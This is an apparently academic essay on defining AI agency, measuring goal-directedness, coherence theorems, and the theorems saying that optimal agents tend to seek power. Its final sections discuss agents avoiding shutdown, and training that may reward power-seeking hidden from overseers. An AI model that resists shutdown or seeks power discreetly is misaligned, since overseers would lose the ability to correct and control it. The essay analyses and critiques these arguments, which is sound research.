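Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the compression test can mistake a lucky accident for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that is optimal for reducing the flow of water through a pipe because it happens to be exactly the right size to block it. They add that when a system makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour is too short to compress.

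The rock is a weak counterexample to the calculation, since "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any description of the rock as an agent. But the example does illustrate that a record of behaviour leaves out what would have happened in different circumstances. The rock would be the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a plumber who wanted to block the wider pipe would choose a bigger rock.

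Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by arriving where it meant to go or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

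0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds only 30% of the time. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the success rates swap and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse lands on the side it didn't choose 75% of the time.

A mouse is an agent if it makes these switches once it has had the chance to learn about the changes. One that always goes right is not an agent, even though nobody could tell the two apart in the original maze.

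Similar experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm, and prove that under five assumptions it correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which few real agents do. Another is that no two agents share a goal. This fails when a robot helps a human pursue the human's goal, and the algorithm then wrongly merges the two into one agent. The informal definition is more widely used than the algorithm; for example, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on the definition.

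Experiments like these also partly answer an objection to the intentional stance. Commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post by jbkjr, Rohin Shah pointed out that if "agent" only means something we can predict from its goals, we still don't know why those predictions should hold in situations unlike any we have seen. jbkjr agreed that expecting them to hold requires further assumptions about how the system works. Moving the cheese lets an experimenter test the predictions in some new situations, but not in all of them.

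### Thermostats, frozen policies and conversations

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The trained policy no longer changes, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they count the whole training process as the agent.

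This makes a system's history relevant again, but in a different way from Dretske's and Butlin's accounts. Those depend on what the system actually learned and why, while this one depends on what the process that created it would have done if the world had worked differently. Suppose the three identical robots from the workshop all have frozen policies. If the machines had been different, the engineers and the training procedure would each have produced a different robot, but the storm would have thrown the same parts together. The engineered and trained robots therefore belong to larger systems that are agents, and the accidental robot doesn't. But if the robots can learn about changes and adapt to them, all three are agents in their own right, whatever their origins.

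How a system was created can also affect what it counts as trying to do. To stop content recommenders from nudging users towards extreme views, researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The recommender would then seem to gain nothing by changing the user's mind, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers fitted the model to past clicks, and people had reacted differently to recommendations, the model would have been different, and so would the recommender's policy. In that case, the recommender's influence on people counts as goal-directed.

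A language model can adapt within a conversation, even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, usually stay fixed while people use it. It is therefore not simply a frozen policy. Suppose a model controls the rewired heater by issuing written commands. After a few surprising temperature readings, or after someone explains what has happened, it may start switching the heater off when the room is cold. It would then have adjusted to the rewiring, which the thermostat couldn't do. Since we let the mouse learn about changes through repeated trials and people learn about them by being told, it would be inconsistent to deny the model either route.

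It is better to treat each command as a decision, and the earlier part of the conversation as the model's opportunity to learn. A model that adapts then counts as an agent even without its training process. We could instead describe the model's policy as one fixed rule that takes it from any conversation to its next reply, so that the policy never changes. But we could describe a person in the same way, with one fixed rule that leads from everything they might experience to everything they would then do. On that description nobody ever adapts, and the definition would exclude people, whom Kenton and colleagues regard as the clearest examples of agents.

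An agent will adapt to only some changes, though. A thermostat with an extra sensor that detects a rewired heater would also pass this test, but it would fail almost any other. The range of changes a system can cope with seems to matter more than whether it can cope with one, which is a reason to measure agency by degree.

### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) provide such a measure, although it doesn't measure the range of changes. They object that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. One can write the same causal model of the mouse with or without separate variables for how the world works, and the algorithm finds an agent only with those variables.

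Their score starts from a proposed goal. For each achievable level of success, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better its predictions are than random guessing. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because such consistent failure is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

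MacDermott and colleagues scored how goal-directed optimal policies were on a grid with a cliff, enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would reach a larger target by luck. When they instead searched for the goal that fitted best, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policies always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

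Computing the score doesn't require knowing a system's history, but the result is sensitive to the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy can get the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, as in McGregor's rational rock example. The score also reflects only the situations a system usually meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

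*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues from such problems that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of its examples is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it steps, so random movement looks the same as a successful search for black holes. This example is a weak objection to the score, because the score is zero whenever every action leads to an equally good result.

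Its objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and in a maze with one piece of cheese these goals predict the same behaviour. The robots that pursue working machines or green lights present the same problem. We can distinguish the goals only by including variables on which they differ and observing cases where they predict different behaviour.

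A newer method by Tom Everitt and colleagues addresses a different problem, which is that a system can fail to reach a goal either because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the ability. They estimate what the system can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. A clumsy robot that does its best would score higher on goal-directedness than a skilful one that makes little effort.

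### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

The choice of hypotheses, goals or variables has affected every verdict so far. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions: an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a further choice, and call the four choices together a reference frame.

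An agent's boundary depends on where we draw it. In an example from Niels Bohr, a person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. To identify the source of an action, we have to choose which causal variables to include. We also need a principle that excludes some goals, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20°. Whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive depends on whether we count any change of output or only a change in the rule.

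This is a philosophical argument, and Abel and colleagues leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to future work. The argument is strongest on the choice of variables, and *Discovering Agents* gives a clear example. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions that the critic rates highly. We find two agents if we include all the variables, one seeking high ratings and the other seeking accurate predictions, but only one agent, seeking reward, if we leave out the details of how the components interact.

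Both descriptions are accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) develops a formal account of when a group of simpler agents counts as a single agent at a higher level of abstraction. For the actor and critic, the single-agent description is a valid simplification of the two-agent one. This makes frame-dependence less troubling, because how the verdicts in different frames are related is not up to us, even if the choice of frame is.

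Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They propose that in any real agent, whatever it is made of, the rules for processing information must change as a result of the agent's own activity. Thermostats, even those with some memory, don't meet this condition because they always apply the same rules.

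However, we can redescribe any system with changing rules as one with fixed rules and a larger memory, by counting whatever changes as memory. We could say that a language model's rules are fixed during a conversation because its weights are, or that they change because earlier text alters how the model processes later text. To apply the condition, Kagan and colleagues must first decide what counts as a rule, which is the sort of choice Abel and colleagues have in mind.

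Agency can depend on a frame of reference without depending on history. A train's speed depends on the frame, since a passenger on board measures it as zero, but it doesn't depend on what set the train moving. Two trains moving in the same way have the same speed in every frame. Similarly, once we choose a frame that refers only to present make-up and dispositions, we must give the three identical robots the same verdict. A property can also depend on history but not on the frame, such as the year in which a mint struck a coin.

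A system's history can still matter, depending on the frame we choose. If we draw the boundary around a thermostat and its designers, the designers' reactions become part of the system's behaviour. If we count only the goals that selection favoured, a system's goals depend on its past. The argument of Abel and colleagues allows both choices and requires neither. Two people can therefore know everything about a thermostat, including who made it and why, and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

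A theorem about agents can avoid this dispute by including the frame (what counts as the system, its actions and its goal) in its assumptions. We can then check whether the fourth robot meets those assumptions without finding out who made it.

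## Must a consistent agent maximise a utility function?

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind: any agent whose preferences are consistent in four respects acts as if it had given every outcome a number and always chose the option with the highest expected number. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent came about. Many writers on AI safety have gone further and predicted that any sufficiently advanced AI will act this way, because an agent that doesn't will lose things it values. That prediction needs several premises that are not part of the theorem.

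### The four axioms

The theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. We write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists the axioms:

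1. Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between them is worse than Y.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

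For the maintenance robot, repairing the machine had the value 1, informing an engineer 0.5 and failing 0. The 0.5 means that the robot likes informing an engineer as much as a gamble with an even chance of repair or failure. The independence axiom lets us substitute that gamble for informing an engineer in any other gamble, so an 80% chance of informing an engineer and otherwise failing is as good as a 40% chance of repairing the machine and otherwise failing.

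Nothing inside the robot has to store these numbers. They summarise what it would choose, and doubling them all would describe the same choices.

### Paying to go in a circle

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them can lose by its own standards. The standard illustration is a money pump, such as the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They have a slice of mushroom pizza and pay one penny to exchange it for pineapple. They then accept a free exchange of pineapple for onion, and another of onion for mushroom. They end up with mushroom pizza again and one penny less.

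If they would pay a penny for each exchange, every round would cost them three cents. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion.

This person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect they care about and worse in none. They could have kept the slice and the penny. We can criticise their choices without having any opinion about toppings, because they would rather have the penny than not.

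Yudkowsky extends the argument from rankings to amounts. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She gave 4 apples for each orange and later accepted only 2 or 3 in return. Someone who never wastes fruit in this way must trade as if each fruit had a consistent value relative to the others. But those values could have been different if the offers had come in a different order.

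### What Savage and the complete class theorem add

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from a large enough set of the agent's preferences. The agent chooses between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. If the agent prefers winning a prize when it rains to winning the same prize when it snows, we can infer that it thinks rain more likely. According to James M. Joyce, Savage wanted axioms that people could accept without already believing in expected utility.

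Savage's axioms do not guarantee that an agent will avoid dominated options, though. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) proves this roughly as follows. The axioms require infinitely many states and give every set of states a probability. Suppose we can number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each state must then have probability zero, although all of them together have probability one. Now take some act and improve its outcome in state n by 1/n units of utility, so that the new act is better in every state. The first thousand states have a total probability of zero, and in all the others the gain is less than 1/1,000, so the expected gain is less than 1/1,000. The same argument works with any number in place of a thousand, so the expected gain must be zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts, even though the new one is certain to turn out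 better.

*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), a conference paper, traces the same problem to Savage's allowing every conceivable act and event. The problem disappears if we restrict which events have probabilities and require the probabilities of infinitely many separate events to add up in the usual way. It also never affects acts with finitely many possible outcomes, so it is unlikely to matter for any machine that people could build. But it means that anyone who cites Savage has to require separately that the agent avoid dominated options.

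By the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances. Suppose the robot has to pack its tools before it knows whether a fault is electrical or mechanical. The electrical kit is worth 10 units of utility if the fault is electrical and nothing if it is mechanical, and the mechanical kit is worth the reverse. A multi-tool is worth 4 either way. Tossing a coin to choose between the two kits has an expected value of 5 whichever fault it is, so taking the multi-tool is dominated. Taking the multi-tool also never maximises expected utility, whatever probabilities the robot assigns, because one of the faults must be at least 50% likely, and packing the kit for that fault has an expected value of at least 5.

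However, the payoffs in this example were utilities from the start. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so we can't use it to show that an agent needs such preferences.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if every capable agent did maximise a utility function, we might learn very little from this. Rohin Shah explains why in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, and let h be a history, here meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far rather than how it was built. Define

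U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximises a utility function. Similarly, McGregor's motionless rock is perfectly rational if we attribute the right beliefs to it. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot either, because it doesn't seem to want anything it could lose.

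The person who paid to go in a circle can also count as maximising a utility function under the same construction. Having a mushroom slice at the start is a different history from having one after three exchanges and a payment. A utility function can rank the second history higher, in which case the person lost nothing they cared about.

To show that going in a circle is a mistake, we have to limit what counts as an outcome, for example to the slice and the money the person ends up with. But this assumes something about what the person cares about, and Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities depend only on the state of the world. He would expect goal-directed behaviour from a system that explicitly stored and maximised a utility function, since the function would have to be fairly simple for the system to store it. We cannot infer from the consistency of a system's choices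 that it has this structure.

John Wentworth (2021) points out in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* that the theorems justify utilities only over outcomes an agent can bet on, whereas economists and AI researchers often assign utilities to complete states of the world that no agent could bet on. He wants to know in what sense a bacterium approximates a utility maximiser and a rock doesn't, so a definition that a rock can satisfy is useless to him.

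Yudkowsky's argument is easier to defend if we read it as applying only to agents that already want something. He describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten more dialysis machines, he saves one person instead of thirty. To save as many people as possible, he must spend as if a life had a consistent price, even if he never thinks of one. One reader complains in a review of the essay that critics usually attack the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the essay never mentions.

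The twitching robot isn't a counterexample to the hospital argument, because the robot isn't trying to save lives or do anything else. But this means we can apply the argument to a system only if we already know that it has a goal and roughly what the goal is about.

Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a machine much more intelligent than us were acting inconsistently, we probably couldn't tell, so it may make sense for us to treat it as consistent. This is reasonable advice for trying to outwit the machine at something we already know it wants, but it doesn't help us find out what it wants.

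### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the claim that agents lose out unless they maximise expected utility. He defines a coherence theorem as one that proves this claim, and argues that none of the theorems people cite does. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose money, apply only to beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes completeness.

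One critic of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that by this standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, because nobody has proved the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that he was using earlier writers' definition. The critic may be right about the word "theorem", but anyone who uses a coherence theorem to predict how an AI will behave still has to defend its assumptions. *Let's look for coherence theorems* restates the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

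Thornley attacks the completeness assumption. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them, but this doesn't make completeness trivial, because an agent can lack a preference in two different ways.

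Suppose you have no preference between two jars that each hold ten dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to one jar, you will prefer that one, so you were indifferent between them. Now suppose you also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. Economists have studied such preferences for decades, and *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) cites work going back to 1962.

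In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It can exchange them for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg alone. It has no preference against either exchange, so it might make both and lose the dollar for nothing.

But the agent can avoid this by following Thornley's proposed rule of never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it previously turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. This leaves it no worse off by its own standards, because it didn't prefer the egg to the album.

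Thornley proves that, even in more complicated cases, the rule never forces the agent to take something it likes less than another available option, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out in advance what it will do. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but Z is even worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so an agent that saw this choice coming would have kept X.

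The agent therefore never has to pursue a dominated strategy, even though no utility function represents its preferences. The rule refers to past choices, but it depends on the agent's present memory of them, not on the agent's origin. If the storm in the scrapyard had given the accidental robot a false memory of turning down an egg, the robot would follow the rule just as an identical engineered robot would.

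### Committees

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth had already given a different description of agents with gaps in their preferences. One such agent prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. If it has only one of the two toppings, it refuses to exchange it for the other.

A two-member committee that can act only by unanimous agreement would behave the same way. Suppose one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom. If we list the pepperoni lover's utility first, plain cheese is worth (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee approves every exchange that adds a topping. It never exchanges pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because either exchange would lower one member's utility and that member would veto it.

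Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is one for an ordinary utility maximiser, and it is finite if there are finitely many outcomes.

These committees matter because many systems have internal states that change with their choices. In a financial market, for example, traders agree only to deals that they expect to leave them no worse off, so an outsider can't drain money from the market through a cycle of trades. The deals a market will accept depend on how its wealth is divided among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. Two markets with the same prices can therefore make different choices, and in general no single utility function describes a market. Wentworth suspects that people are more like committees than like single maximisers. His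 result doesn't cover choices under uncertainty, and he calls extending it to them a wide-open problem.

However, vetoes can stop a committee from reaching an outcome that all its members prefer. Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) develops an argument by Nate Soares that such committees tend to turn into utility maximisers. Suppose John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They have a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to exchange it for anchovy. John vetoes this. If he hadn't, David would have vetoed any later offer to exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. So they keep the mushroom, although both would prefer pepperoni.

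John and David could both gain from a contract. John agrees to allow some exchanges of mushroom for anchovy, and in return David agrees to allow some exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. With the right odds, they get anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. The contract fills the gap in the committee's preferences. Wentworth concludes that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them.

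In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the committee needs a contract only because it considers one trade at a time. An agent that foresees the second offer can accept the anchovy as a step towards pepperoni and leave its preferences incomplete. Wentworth objected that real agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can still treat the future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of the second offer, and the agent would accept it, taking the anchovy now gives it an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. If the agent has a preference between this lottery and the mushroom, it chooses the one it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

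This is a good answer for an agent that can plan, but it gives less reason to think that the gaps in the agent's preferences will last. Thornley hopes that designers can use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, but he acknowledges that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. If it came to prefer the album to the egg, for example, it would never do anything it now objects to.

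### Where the pressure comes from

We have a different reason to doubt the prediction if the agent doesn't plan ahead. If it keeps its mushroom pizza, it never finds out that it could have had pepperoni, so the missed opportunity gives it no reason to change its preferences. The pressure to change them has to come from something that responds to the results of many trades, such as a designer, evolution or a training procedure.

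Even then, the effect depends on the environment. Thornley considers a designer who has to decide how a short-sighted agent will choose between A and B. In half of the situations it will meet, choosing B would lead to an improved version of A, and in the other half choosing A would lead to an improved version of B. An agent that chooses A with probability p then misses an improvement with probability

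0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

This is the same for every p, so the designer gains nothing by giving the agent a fixed preference. But if situations of the first kind make up 60% of the total, an agent that always chooses B misses an improvement only 40% of the time, so the designer has a reason to complete the agent's preferences.

Selection can also supply the restriction on outcomes that Shah found missing. Defenders of the original argument point out that most training procedures score a system on the results it achieves. A system that wastes energy running in circles scores lower, so training will tend to remove the habit, even though some utility function over histories ranks running in circles highest. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the coherence arguments give us reason to expect a pressure towards goal-directedness. AI Impacts'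 *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* holds that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, but that agents may still tend to become more coherent.

This is the most plausible version of the argument, but it relies on how the system was selected, so it is a selection theorem at best. Its predictions also depend on the kind of training. Training that scores only results should produce consistency about results, while training that also scores how the system achieves them could produce a system that cares about its own actions.

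*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) illustrates the difference with an automated trader. One version maximises only profit. Another has a utility of 1 for doing whatever the first would do if that is legal, and for making no trade if it isn't. Both maximise a utility function, but only the first will break the law for money. According to the post, the second would be harder to train, because a trader's profit is known every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The post suggests training the profit-seeker first and then training a second system to imitate it except where the profit-seeker breaks the rules, which would require about two training runs instead of one.

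The philosopher Adam Bales concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that how we formally model an AI's decisions can matter less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop. The two traders illustrate this, because we could confirm that both satisfy all four axioms without finding out which of them would break the law.

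## Do most goals give an agent reason to survive and gain power?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any final goal gives an agent reason to stay alive, keep its goal, improve its own thinking and acquire technology and resources, because these help with nearly everything else. If this is right, we can predict some of an automated trader's behaviour, for example, without knowing what it wants. Stephen Omohundro put forward the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012.

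*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Stuart Russell's point that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot that doesn't care about its own existence still has reason to avoid a collision on the way to the coffee machine.

### Useful things and things worth pursuing

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's definition contains an inference. Because having certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals, Bostrom concludes that many agents will probably pursue those things. But Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, even though a billion dollars would help him with most of his aims. He would rather have the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway.

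Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that many arguments about catastrophic risk need the much stronger conclusion that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. By analogy, money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

In decision theory, a utility function covers everything the agent cares about. Thorstad's scruples are therefore part of his goal, and robbing a bank doesn't serve that goal on balance. We need to know how many goals are like his in this respect, and the best-known theorems on the subject are attempts to count them.

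### The cupboard and the workshop

Suppose the maintenance robot has to choose between two doors. One leads to a cupboard, where it will switch off for good. The other leads to the workshop, where it can choose between three permanent jobs: repairing machines, guarding the gate or sorting screws. It can't come back through either door, and it cares only about which of these four end states it reaches. If each is equally likely to be the one it values most, the workshop is the right choice with probability 3/4.

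The workshop has the advantage because the robot can pick the best of three jobs there, not because it is likely to dislike the cupboard. The robot is as likely to prefer the cupboard to guarding the gate as the reverse.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind. Their environments have finitely many states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. They define the power of a state s as

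POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total an agent can earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The workshop has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

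These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function gave 1 to the cupboard and 0 to everything else, the cupboard would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to different states. Suppose the robot's rewards are 10 for the cupboard, 5 for repairing machines, 3 for guarding the gate and 0 for sorting screws. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers. The cupboard is best in the 6 that give it the 10, and the workshop is best in the other 18. The ratio is the same for any four different numbers.

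Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another when the first action wins or ties this kind of vote in every such family of permutations. They prove that this happens if the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with some states relabelled, and if the agent can't reach either set of futures in another way.

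There is a simpler result for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. For most reward functions, it is optimal for such an agent to avoid getting stuck in any particular state if there are others it could stay in. Researchers usually model shutdown as a state with no exit, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a "game over" state, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Escaping is therefore optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, although few of them resemble the real scoring system.

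The result depends on the agent's patience. If the robot cared only about its next state, it would compare the cupboard with the workshop itself and be equally likely to prefer either. The result also doesn't follow trivially from the definition of power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

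### When training supplies the goal

The figure of 3/4 is the proportion of possible goals that favour the workshop. It equals the probability that a real robot should choose the workshop only if those goals are equally likely. Suppose engineers want robots that switch off when told to, and nine in ten of the robots they train value the cupboard most. The workshop is then the right choice for only one robot in ten, although 18 of the 24 permutations still favour it. If the workshop offered 999 jobs instead of three, it would be best for 999 in 1,000 possible goals, but still for only one in ten of these robots.

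Thorstad makes a similar objection with a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but does little to increase the chance that he would have turned out a criminal.

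Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Training could also favour gaining power more strongly than the count of goals suggests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that power often leads to results that earn reward. If overseers penalise the power-seeking they notice, they may inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly. The objection therefore doesn't tell us whether a particular training procedure makes power-seeking more or less likely than the count suggests, so we have to study the procedure to find out.

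### Agents that fall short of optimal

Trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, so the original theorems don't strictly apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, which can hold for any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting makes it choose A, we can rearrange that setting to make it choose B. If there are always n ways to do this, and they never lead to the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings produce B as produce A. For the robot, n is three, because we can swap the cupboard's reward with that of any of the jobs.

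The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. Suppose a dial has six positions, and the robot goes to the cupboard at position 1 and to the workshop at the other five. This rule is retargetable towards the workshop. A robot that goes to the cupboard whatever the dial shows isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli then treat a whole training procedure as the decision-maker. Its setting is the reward function that engineers give it, and its choice is what the trained policy does. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts in a room with a key and has to go through other rooms to find a sword. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, Butlin's example of an agent, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no such reward will make it leave. A procedure that explores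 better can train a policy to stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which is worth more.

They speculate that more capable training procedures will generally be more retargetable, since engineers want procedures that can teach many different tasks. If so, such procedures would produce power-seeking policies for most reward functions. This version of the theorem covers more systems, but it depends more on how an agent was built, because retargetability is a property of the training procedure rather than of the policy it produces. Engineers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling reward values, so a result about most reward functions may not hold for the ones they choose.

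A trained system's goal may also differ from its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, as a warning about their own loose use of the term "reward function". In it, Turner argues that reward changes a network's parameters during training, but the network need not end up pursuing reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. The robot's engineers might reward it for repairing machines and get a robot that pursues green lights. To apply the theorem about optimal policies to that robot, we would need to know what it values, and its reward function is only partial evidence of that.

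### What counts as one outcome?

Even if all goals are equally likely, how many of them favour survival depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which an agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

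Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two unattractive options. If they accept the result, they must also accept that we could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, they give up the assumption that we can predict an agent's choice by counting states.

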